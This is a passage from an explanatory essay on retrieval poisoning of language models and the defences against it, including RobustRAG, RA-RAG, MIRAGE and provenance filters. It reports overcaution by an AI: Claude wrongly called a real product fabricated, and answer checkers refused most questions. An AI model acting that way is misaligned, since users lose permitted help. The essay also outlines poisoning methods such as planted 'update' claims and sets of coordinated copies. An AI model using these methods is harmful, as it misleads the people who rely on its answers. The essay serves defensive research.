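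Claude's failure is harder to explain. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than three weeks after OpenClaw got its name, so the model's training data probably didn't cover it, and Claude may have mistaken an unfamiliar name for an invented one. But Claude didn't reject Hermes Agent, another agent program, in three clean runs, or any of eight ordinary developer tools. The task mattered too. The researchers rewrote four of the tasks so that the skill would only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude's false rejections fell from 80% to zero, though it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases.

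A risky task justifies demanding stronger evidence before recommending a skill for it, but the risk has no bearing on whether OpenClaw is a real product. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a false rejection if it called the product either fabricated or unsafe. Software that runs a payroll unsupervised could fairly be called unsafe, but calling OpenClaw fabricated was false whatever the task, and the real search results were evidence against it. A proportionate answer would have been that OpenClaw exists, that the model couldn't confirm the safety of any particular skill, and that the user should check a skill before installing it.

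Excessive distrust is therefore the same kind of error of judgment as credulity, because in both cases the answer doesn't match the evidence. ASR doesn't measure this error, since a model that rejected every unfamiliar product would get a perfect score of zero. Attackers can even benefit from it, because when invented brands fill a category, a defensive model may reject the real brands along with the invented ones.

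A model's mistaken distrust can also make readers doubt true claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with a model's fact-checks. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but when it labelled a true one as false, people became less likely to believe it.

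## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A model that is more suspicious of everything it reads rejects more true claims as well as more false ones, so many researchers have instead changed how the system handles documents. The system can question the model about each passage separately, give some sources more weight, compare claims before the model sees them, or search again. Each method assumes some limit on what the attacker can do.

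### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one false passage can affect how it treats the other nine, for example with a claim that they are out of date. RobustRAG, a system introduced by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by showing the model one passage at a time and combining the ten answers. The model can reply "I don't know" if a passage is irrelevant. A false passage can then change only one of the ten answers. Pan and colleagues' voting used the same idea, but Xiang and colleagues can also prove, for particular questions, that no attack of a given size would change the result.

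The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system counts votes. Suppose an attacker gets one false passage into the top ten, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. If the nine remaining genuine passages vote 6 to 3 for the right answer, the false passage can only make it 6 to 4. In general, the right answer is safe if, among the genuine passages,

votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up > number of false passages

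When one passage in ten was false, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. The guarantee holds whatever the false passage says, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones, and has the model answer from the rest without the passages. It counts each keyword once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word. With Mistral-7B, a small model, this version answered 71% of short-answer questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for plain RAG, but it could guarantee correct answers under attack for only 38%.

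An actual attack did much less damage to RobustRAG than the worst case allows. A false passage in the style of PoisonedRAG cut plain RAG's accuracy to 16%, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time. RobustRAG still answered 72% of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded 15% of the time.

The guarantee weakens as false passages are added and disappears when they make up five of the ten, because the genuine passages no longer outnumber them. It can fail with fewer false passages, since only passages that contain the right answer add votes for it. If two genuine passages give the right answer and the rest produce "I don't know", two false passages can tie the vote and three can win it. This may be common, given how few correct passages Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary questions. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone when false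 ones outnumber useful ones.

Separating the passages also stops the model from combining facts. If one passage names a supplier and another gives the expiry date of that supplier's certificate, the model can't answer a question that needs both facts. Xiang and colleagues focused on questions that don't require combining passages. Grouping passages would help, but it would also give a false passage more influence. If ten passages were split into five pairs, one false passage would control a fifth of the votes instead of a tenth. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as plain RAG.

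*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that avoids the repeated model calls. The method groups the retrieved passages into every possible set of a fixed size, such as two, and computes an embedding for each set. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the sets, and the model answers from the set at the cluster's centre. With a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, this reduced ASR to 1% on one question dataset, with 71% of answers correct.

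The guarantee holds only if more than half of the sets contain no false passages, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be genuine. If each set is a pair, ten passages make 45 sets. Two false passages leave 28 clean sets, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. The guarantee limits only how far the meaning of the selected text can shift, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

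A simple vote treats a national laboratory and a seller's blog as equals. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one source that is right 90% of the time, which says "yes", and two that are each right 60% of the time, which both say "no". A majority vote gives "no". But if the sources make their mistakes independently, the best weight for each one is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

weight = ln(reliability ÷ (1 − reliability))

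The first source gets ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. Each of the others gets ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, for a total of 0.81, so "yes" wins. This is equivalent to Bayes' rule. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "yes" are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The system still needs an estimate of each source's reliability. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) produce one without manual fact-checking. Their system, RA-RAG, answers 200 test questions from each source separately. It gives the sources equal weight at first and treats the most common answer to each question as provisionally true. It then scores each source by how often its answers match those, gives higher-scoring sources more weight, and repeats the vote until the scores settle.

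One question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, the correct date. RA-RAG chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the source giving that date at 89%, and of the other two at 26% and 32%.

RA-RAG weights each source's vote by multiplying its reliability by the total number of sources and subtracting 1, instead of using log-odds. In the yes-or-no example, with only three sources, "yes" gets 1.7 and "no" gets 1.6, so the reliable source barely wins. If there are nine sources and the other six don't answer, "yes" gets 7.1 and "no" gets 8.8, so the reliable source loses. This weighting can be sensible when a question has many possible answers, because two honest sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. But an attacker who controls two sources will make them give the same wrong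 answer.

Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some right about 90% of the time and others only 10%. Ordinary majority voting became much less accurate once more than four were unreliable, while their method, RA-RAG, held up well. They also tried the method on real people, using news searches to check their claims. It estimated that one politician's claims were true 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to PolitiFact. For another, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. The news searches may have returned fact-checks of the same claims, which would have made the test easier.

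The method can handle many sources without using many tokens if it consults only the most reliable ones. In one test with 1,000 sources, consulting all of them took about 627,000 tokens per question and gave 78.0% accuracy. Consulting only the four most reliable sources with relevant information took about 5,400 tokens and gave 76.8%.

Copying undermines both the vote and the reliability estimates. If the two 60% sources took their answer from the same place, they should count as one source, with a weight of 0.41. Now suppose an attacker runs five of nine sources and publishes the same claims on all of them. In the first round, these five outvote the other four on every question. RA-RAG then gives the five perfect scores and marks the honest sources wrong whenever they disagree, and later rounds reinforce the mistake. RA-RAG probably withstood a majority of bad sources in the simulation because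 those sources didn't always give the same wrong answer.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked account would keep its high reliability rating until the next update, and that specialist topics may have too few sources to compare. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) takes reliability from other information, such as search rank, instead of estimating it. It looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another and gives priority to the more reliable ones. Its guarantees therefore depend on how well rank reflects reliability. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use rank because attackers can manipulate it.

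### Checking claims against one another

A system can also look for contradictions before the model answers. *MIRAGE* takes 20 retrieved passages and treats each sentence as a claim. A small model compares claims from different passages and classifies whether they support or contradict each other. The system also searches for objections to the top-ranked claims by adding words such as "myth" and "retraction" to the query. It scores each claim mainly by how many others support it, with a small bonus for sites such as Wikipedia, and drops claims that fit badly with the rest. If the remaining claims pass a final check, the model answers from them. Otherwise it ignores the documents and answers from its stored knowledge.

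The tests used long answers, such as biographies, under three conditions: all the passages were genuine (clean), half were altered to contain errors (mixed), or all were altered (polluted). The table gives average factuality scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 75.9 without any documents.

| Condition | Plain RAG | MIRAGE | Questions on which the documents passed MIRAGE's check (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
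| Clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| Mixed | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6 |
| Polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

In the polluted condition, the score of 78.0 came entirely from the model's stored knowledge, so this fallback wouldn't help with a recent event or an obscure product.

It is also unclear what the final check detected. Documents fail this check if more than 98% of the links between the remaining claims are contradictions, or if those claims come from fewer than two websites. In the polluted condition, removing the website requirement lowered the score by 26.5%, while removing the contradiction test lowered it by 4.9%. The model that altered the passages was told not to include web addresses, and MIRAGE treats all passages without an address as coming from one unknown website. If the altered passages lost their addresses, the website requirement could have rejected them without the check detecting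 anything false.

The mixed condition is better evidence that comparing claims helps, but the researchers altered each passage separately, so the false passages had no common story. An attacker who writes several pages can make them agree, and the MIRAGE paper acknowledges that coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy. The method is cheap. For each question, it needs one call to the main model, which costs less than 0.05 cents, and at most a few hundred comparisons by the small model.

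When documents disagree, a system can also tell the user so. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) turns disagreement into a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two passages support different answers, and for each passage, 0.8 of the belief goes to its answer and 0.2 is left uncommitted. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A standard rule for combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which leaves only 11% of the belief uncommitted. EVIDENTIALRAG can instead add the conflict to the uncommitted share, bringing that share to 68%. Depending on the result, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

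On ambiguous questions, a defence that measures conflict between passages reduced the rate of made-up or unsupported answers to an estimated 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system, Corrective RAG. But there is no conflict to measure if every passage repeats the same false claim.

### Searching for evidence that is missing

A model can't produce the right answer by combining passages if none of them contains it and the model doesn't already know it. Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) created 48 such cases about fictional people, archives and vaults for *Socrates-RAG*. In each one, the first search returned several pages supporting the same false answer. An official record elsewhere in the collection gave either the correct answer or a detail needed to find it.

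Socrates-RAG lists the possible answers and what would have to be true for each one. It picks an unsettled premise that would distinguish between the answers and searches for a record that settles it. It can use what it finds to write a second query. For example, if the first record identifies the archive that holds a person's papers, the second search can look for that archive's storage location. The system answers only if it finds an official record that supports the answer, directly or through a linked record. Otherwise, it says it can't determine the answer.

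Zhao and colleagues compared Socrates-RAG with ordinary searching by the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both methods had two extra searches and the same rule about when to answer. Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 questions correctly, and ordinary searching answered 38. Both answered all 24 questions that needed one official record. Of the 24 that needed two, Socrates-RAG answered 21 and ordinary searching answered 14. In most of the questions that only Socrates-RAG answered correctly, its second query used a detail from the first record, while the ordinary queries stayed broad and kept finding copies of the false claim.

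RobustRAG gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases because it could use only the initial pages. Another defence, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then checks the rest against the model's stored knowledge. It gave a wrong answer in 24 cases and no answer in the other 24. These results don't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, since the false pages agreed with each other and no page contained the correct answer.

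Questioning premises took about 60% longer than ordinary searching and produced 84% more text. Its advantage is also narrower than the overall scores suggest. In earlier trials where the initial pages included the relevant record numbers, it solved 12 of 12 cases and ordinary searching solved 11. Zhao and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the method. Its answering rule relies on recognising an official record from its text, so a forged record might satisfy it.

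### What attack success rates leave out

The usual way to test a defence is to see how far it lowers ASR. *Prevented is Not Protected* shows how this can mislead. The study collected four answers to each question: with and without a planted passage, and with and without the defence. This makes it possible to count the attacks a defence stopped and also the cases in which the attacker's answer appeared only after someone turned the defence on:

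net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced

On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others. An adapted version of RobustRAG removed it from 15 and introduced it in 15. With either defence, the number of responses giving the attacker's answer stayed at 60, so counting only the prevented attacks would make two apparently useless defences look effective.

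Those counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, so they included responses that mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read TrustRAG's 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. The other 14 responses mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. The researchers then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table shows both counts, out of 100 questions from each set.

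| Defence | HotpotQA: contains the false answer | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: contains the false answer | Natural Questions: endorses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG (adapted) | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG (adapted) | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG by the first measure and clearly worse by the second. Endorsement is the better measure of credulity, though the judge gave no definite verdict on 26 of 95 responses. It agreed with people on 64 of the other 69. The warning did worse than no defence on both measures. Llama-3-8B, an old and small model, wrote all of these answers, so the rankings may not hold for newer models.

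TrustRAG's low endorsement rate doesn't show that its answers were useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions with nothing planted, the judge couldn't tell whether 147 of its answers were correct. Some were long and may have been vague.

How well a defence performs in tests also depends on the number of planted passages. The same study tested a detector that looks for suspicious gaps between the passages' retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five, because the planted passages then filled the model's entire prompt and none of them stood out.

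Refusals distort ASR in another way, because a system that never answers scores zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes a defence that came close to this. The thesis tested a system that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Without a defence, planting five passages per question made the system give the attacker's figure on 33 of 150 questions.

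One study tested all seven combinations of three defences, and six met its target for attack success rate (ASR). But every combination that checked answers against their cited evidence met the target by refusing 69 to 80% of the questions under attack. The checker never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that it failed to confirm the answer. It also refused many questions when there were no planted claims, which lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points. The fraud warning that Kanaan and colleagues tested had a similar drawback.

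Tan and colleagues deal with this by setting a minimum accuracy and looking for the lowest attack success rate a defence can reach without falling below it. Reporting refusals separately would make the trade-off even clearer.

The effective defence with the least overhead in He's thesis used a list of approved documents and removed passages from any others, without judging their claims. Accuracy didn't fall measurably in the main set-up, but it fell 32 points in a variant. Such a filter would also remove a genuine amendment that nobody had added to the list. When He tested this, accuracy again didn't fall measurably, but only because the amendment's wording reached the model through summaries of the documents, which the system stored in a separate index that the filter didn't check. Planted text could reach the model in the same way.

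## Is this a failure of judgment or a security problem?

A list of approved documents can protect a system without improving the model's judgment, whereas a search for missing evidence works by giving the model more information to judge with. Which kind of defence deserves more effort depends on why the model repeats planted claims.

One view is that models repeat planted claims because they judge evidence badly. Models also repeat false or outdated claims that nobody planted, and they respond to features, such as repetition, that have little to do with truth. In many experiments, they had enough evidence to reject the false claim. If this view is right, developers could solve much of the problem by training models to weigh evidence better.

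The other view is that this is a security problem. An attacker controls part of what the model reads and can fake any feature that the model has learned to trust. The model's performance on ordinary documents then matters less than its performance on documents an attacker would choose. A document's text can't prove where it came from, so the people who run the system have to establish its origin and history by some means other than having the model read it.

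### Mistakes that need no attacker

Outdated medical guidance and ordinary Reddit posts led models into errors, although nobody had written them to fool a model. Honest publishing also produces a lot of misleading repetition. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles. In a sample of the matches, most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated material, and journalists count such copies as one source.

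The researchers then tested whether models do the same. They showed four models claims about invented people, so that stored knowledge couldn't help. Each claim was backed by either one report or three identical reports from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three. The somewhat larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

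Medical research has the same problem when one trial appears in several publications. The results of ProMISe, a trial of treatment for septic shock, appeared in a main paper and again in a longer report, which may add detail but isn't a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses this example, found that models can recognise that two reports come from the same trial and still give them too much weight.

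Models can also follow advice that they have been told is uninformative or always wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with the answer of a "predictor" and how often the predictor is right. If it is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. If it is right 0% of the time, its answer rules that option out. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

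The way a system divides text can change a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text moved the models 10 to 33 percentage points towards the answer it supported, even though the words and their order were the same. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record moved the models 9 to 32 points away from the answer the text supported. An engineer's choice of how to divide documents therefore also affects how much each source counts.

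These results show that the weakness exists without an attacker, but they don't show that attackers are a minor part of the problem. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. Most stories that newspapers reprint are presumably true, so a reader who mistakes reprints for confirmation will usually be right anyway. An attacker can make the same habit fail on a question the attacker chooses. Similarly, many software vulnerabilities are ordinary programming errors that do little harm until somebody exploits them.

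### Evidence that models had and did not use

The case for calling this a failure of judgment is strongest where the model could have recognized the claim as false. When a false article was at the top of the search results in Shah and Ozgur's simulated web, people answered 93% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 got 18% right.

GPT-5 might have failed there because it searched too little. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, removed the need to search by putting all the evidence in the prompt. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the most informative trials, one source disagreed with the other three and backed its estimate with a sound description of its method and a statistic that couldn't be right.

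One such statistic was a 95% confidence interval running from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The margin of error for a sample of that size is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The true interval would be about 3.5 points wide, and the reported one was 0.06. When the researchers showed models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, they identified the specific flaw in 95 to 100% of cases. (They were much worse at spotting the impossible statistic in a marketing scenario, so not every failure there reflects an unused ability.)

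In the chat, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence on the models about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its written reasoning on the customer scenario, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

Telling models to check the numbers had mixed results. Reliance on a source was scored from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following this one). With a checklist that named the flaws to look for, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source with impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and its reliance on valid statistics fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for Opus, since its reliance fell about twice as much for the impossible statistics. But writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaws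 in advance. With the same checklist, Qwen 32B also relied on the impossible statistics more than before.

A careful forger could also avoid the flaw. An interval from 73.3% to 76.7% would be just as false and would pass every check on the list. Better judgment is worth having because it would catch careless lies and make the rest harder to write, but it wouldn't expose a false number that is consistent with everything else on the page.

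### What the text cannot reveal

Some facts about a document aren't in its text at all. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no reader can always distinguish copying from confirmation by reading the reports. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many.) Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both support it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true is 70%. If the two are independent, it is

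0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845

or about 84.5%. The reader sees the same two reports either way, so any single answer must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two situations.

Judgment is still useful despite the proof. A reader who knew that half of all second reports were copies could calculate the right answer, about 75%, and would be well calibrated over many such cases. But an attacker can change how often reports are copies, and the reader couldn't detect the change from the reports alone.

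Similar wording is an unreliable clue to copying. Bara tested software that groups reports by similarity of meaning. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources changed it by 0.04. Metales and colleagues got a similar result with a detector that compares wording. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles rewritten by each of three language models.

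Source labels are just as easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the name is unverified. In the experiment with invented people, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when three copies of each came from one outlet, but 71% when the copies came from three different outlets. An attacker can acquire an outlet's name very cheaply, as Stoner did for his card-game hoax.

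Those who see this as a security problem therefore have good grounds for handling provenance outside the model. Metales and colleagues tried this by grouping reports that seemed to share an origin and showing the model only one from each group. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and measured how many of the false ones phi4 accepted. Without the filter, phi4 accepted 57 to 67%, depending on the attack. The filter cut this to 9% for plain copies and 14% for AI rewrites, though phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The rate was 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details that made them look like separate reporting. They have no solution for outlets that agree on a lie without copying one another.

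Provenance information also helps only if the model uses it properly. When a note in the prompt stated that three reports were reprints of one wire story, phi4 and Llama 3.2 accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none, even though it had accepted 64% after a single report and three reprints provide the same evidence as one. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to reject the claim instead of counting the reports once. Much of this may be due to the forced choice between true and false. When Gemini could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report.

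Knowing a document's origin doesn't show that it gives a fair picture either. Bara points out that people can lie about where information came from, and that two unconnected reports can share a hidden source of error. An attacker may not need false documents. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes using truthful evidence to lead agents to believe rumours about real events, such as the Germanwings crash. Checking each item would reveal nothing wrong, and a vote among several agents would add little protection if they had all read the same selection of evidence.

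Developers' rules against obeying instructions found in documents do not settle whether a model should believe the documents' claims.

### How much three agreeing pages are worth

The two views differ less once a reader tries to calculate how much to believe. Suppose someone asks whether the Tarnwell jug also removes arsenic, and the odds that it does are 1 to 20 before the agent reads anything. The agent then finds three pages reporting successful tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

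If the pages are independent, their ratios multiply to 64. The odds become 64 to 20, or 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. If all three pages took the result from the same press release, they count as one. The odds are then 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. The same three pages can therefore justify "probably" or "probably not", depending on whether they share a source, which may not be clear from the pages themselves.

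Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Three journalists who each read the same laboratory report could all be misled by a faulty test, but their agreement makes it less likely that any of them misread the result. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how many independent reports such a group is worth:

effective number of reports = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

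Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. With three reports and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.5. The formula is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size. As a rough guide, it gives the three pages a combined ratio of 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8, which would make the probability that the jug removes arsenic 29%.

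Telling a model to count each source once can therefore make it discount further reports from the same source too much. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt disclosed how strongly the reports depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to it without further instruction. When told to count only the earliest report from each source, both models did so in all 744 cases, and their answers ended up about 21 percentage points from the correct probability (root mean square error). The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports from each source were exact copies, but less accurate when they were independent. A fixed rule evidently can't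 replace information about how the reports are related.

All of these calculations assume that nobody planted the pages. Suppose that honest pages make the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, which gives the ratio of 4. Now let an attacker write 30% of the pages, all of which make the claim whether or not it is true:

chance that a page makes the claim if it is true = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

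chance that a page makes the claim if it is false = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.86 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.95. Attackers also tend to plant pages in groups, so the table includes a case with a 30% chance that the attacker wrote all three.

| How the three agreeing pages came about | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and independent | 64 | 76% |
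| Honest, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 8 | 29% |
| Honest, with one common origin | 4 | 17% |
| Each page has a separate 30% chance of being planted | 7.5 | 27% |
| There is a 30% chance that one attacker planted all three | 2.2 | 10% |

In the last case, three agreeing pages are weaker evidence than one page known to be honest, and a larger number of agreeing pages is weaker still. If the agent found ten pages and all ten made the claim, the combined ratio would be only 1.25, which would raise the probability from 5% to about 6%. Honest testers sometimes disagree even about a true claim, so unanimous agreement among ten pages is much more likely to be the work of an attacker.

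A page that reports a failed test still counts fully as evidence. This attacker would never write one, so it must be honest, and it divides the odds that the claim is true by 4. Two pages making the claim, each with a separate 30% chance of being planted, would together multiply those odds by slightly less, 3.8. An agent therefore has good reason to look for disagreement instead of more support. But this depends on knowing what the attacker wants, since a rival manufacturer might plant reports of failed tests, just as CorruptRAG plants denials of correct answers.

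A reader who assumes that everyone on the web is honest will therefore get the wrong answer even if their arithmetic is perfect. Good judgment has to include an estimate of who might have planted the evidence and what they want. Security engineers call this a threat model, so to that extent the two views are the same.

They still differ over who can control the numbers. If an attacker knows that readers assume the 30% in the example, they can plant more pages to raise it. At 60%, the ratio for a single page falls to about 1.35. A model can respond by becoming more cautious, but then it also gets less use out of honest pages. Only someone who decides what enters the collection or the search results can bring the 60% back down. Chen and colleagues argue that costs also favour the attacker, who needs only a few cheap pages, while the defender has to check sources and their independence for every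 query.

An attacker can also choose the method most likely to work. In the experiment that found frontier models harder to poison, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer about 49% of the time on average across the four kinds of planted claim, but 79% of the time when the claim appeared as an update. An attacker who knew this would use the update, so 79% is the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. The average is more useful for estimating how the model handles falsehoods that nobody designed to exploit its weaknesses.

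### Rejection, doubt and unavoidable error

Better judgment can help only as far as the available evidence allows. Sometimes the evidence is enough to reject the planted claim, sometimes it justifies only doubt, and sometimes a reader who weighed it perfectly would still believe something false.

In some cases, models had enough evidence to reject the false claim, and a better reader with the same information would have done better. Clear examples are GPT-5's errors in the invented web, the impossible confidence intervals, and the news questions on which models abandoned an answer they already knew. The scam websites also count, because models recognised nearly all of them when asked directly. Bixonimania counts for any model that had read the paper stating that it was made up.

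"Available" evidence has to include evidence the model could easily have looked up. GPT-5.4 could usually recognize a false document when the relevant records were in its prompt, but not when it had to search for them. Deciding when to stop searching is a judgment, so most of those errors count as poor judgment even though the model never saw all the records. The fictitious card-game champion is a borderline case, because the two sources looked independent to anyone who didn't follow the citation.

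A model should doubt a claim when it is unfamiliar and nothing independent supports or contradicts it. The claims about invented people are the clearest example, since the true and false ones came with the same kind of report. Other examples are mostly the invented products in SearchGEO, the hot-dog ranking and other data voids, news from after a model's training, and notices about rescheduled exams. A model couldn't have known that these claims were false. Its mistake was to state them as fact, or act on them, instead of reporting that they came from one unverified page.

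Letting a model express doubt solves only part of the problem. When Metales and colleagues allowed phi4 to answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims after one report, but for only 4% after three copies of that report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually unsure after one report but accepted every claim after three differently worded reports. An attacker could easily have supplied the extra reports in both cases.

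Even a model with perfect judgment would make some errors. Suppose a company checks its files carefully and only one document in 1,000 is false. An assistant that believes those files will be right 99.9% of the time, and doubting every document would make it nearly useless. If an attacker gets a false price list into the files, the assistant will repeat it, and so would a careful employee. Some knowledge-base attacks are close to this case, including the main *PoisonedRAG* test, where the model usually read only planted passages. A model that knew the correct answer could have resisted, but for an obscure fact it would have had no evidence against the planted claim. Hacked accounts and forged official records can cause similar errors. Controlling who can add documents would prevent many of these errors, but training the model to judge what it reads better would not.

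Frontier models resist poisoning unevenly, which fits these distinctions. Stored knowledge can justify rejecting a claim that flatly contradicts it, but often justifies only doubt about a claim presented as an update. More knowledgeable models will probably get better at rejecting contradictions, but that knowledge won't help them determine whether an unfamiliar product exists or who wrote the pages about it.

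### Should trust be the starting point?

When the evidence justifies only doubt, a model's answer depends heavily on how much it trusts unknown sources by default. Philosophers have argued about how far to trust testimony since the eighteenth century. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume held that people trust testimony only because experience has shown that it usually matches the facts. His grounds for suspicion included witnesses who contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, or have a stake in what they claim.

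His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people have a powerful innate tendency to accept what others tell them, according to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*. He thought this tendency was unlimited in children and that adults learn to resist it. Reid used the word "credulity" for this natural tendency, not for a fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the modern versions of Hume's and Reid's views. Philosophers who follow Hume say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while those who follow Reid say that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to. The usual objections are that Reid's side would let someone believe a random blogger, and that Hume's is too strict because a small child couldn't justifiably believe a parent, and a visitor to a strange city couldn't believe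 a passer-by's directions to a hotel.

Many of the failures in the experiments break both rules. The agents in the invented web had found a contradiction between sources, or could have found one with another search, and some of the models in the workplace chat had noted that the interval was suspicious. Reid's followers say that such reasons for doubt should override trust. The dispute matters mainly for cases such as an invented product that no other source mentions. Reid's rule seems to let a model believe the page in such a case, at least if the model knows nothing about how sellers use the web, while Hume's does not.

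Hume's rule is the safer starting point for the open web. When a visitor picks a passer-by to ask for directions, the passer-by has had no chance to prepare a lie. But a web page that appears in answer to a question may exist because its author expected that question and hoped to profit from the answer, much like a stranger who approaches the visitor to recommend a hotel.

Hume's tests need some adjustment, though, because an attacker can easily invent many witnesses and their characters. An interest in the claim is often harder to hide. Even when a page doesn't name its author, a reader can ask who would gain if people believed that a particular jug removes arsenic. Demanding positive reasons for everything would also lead to a regress, because an agent that checks one website against another needs a reason to trust the second. At some point it has to rely on a source that someone has vouched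 for.

A model's initial trust in a document should therefore depend on who could have written it. A shop's assistant can begin by trusting the shop's own price list, provided the shop controls who can edit it. An agent that finds the Tarnwell jug's test results on an unfamiliar website should first look for the laboratory that ran the tests.
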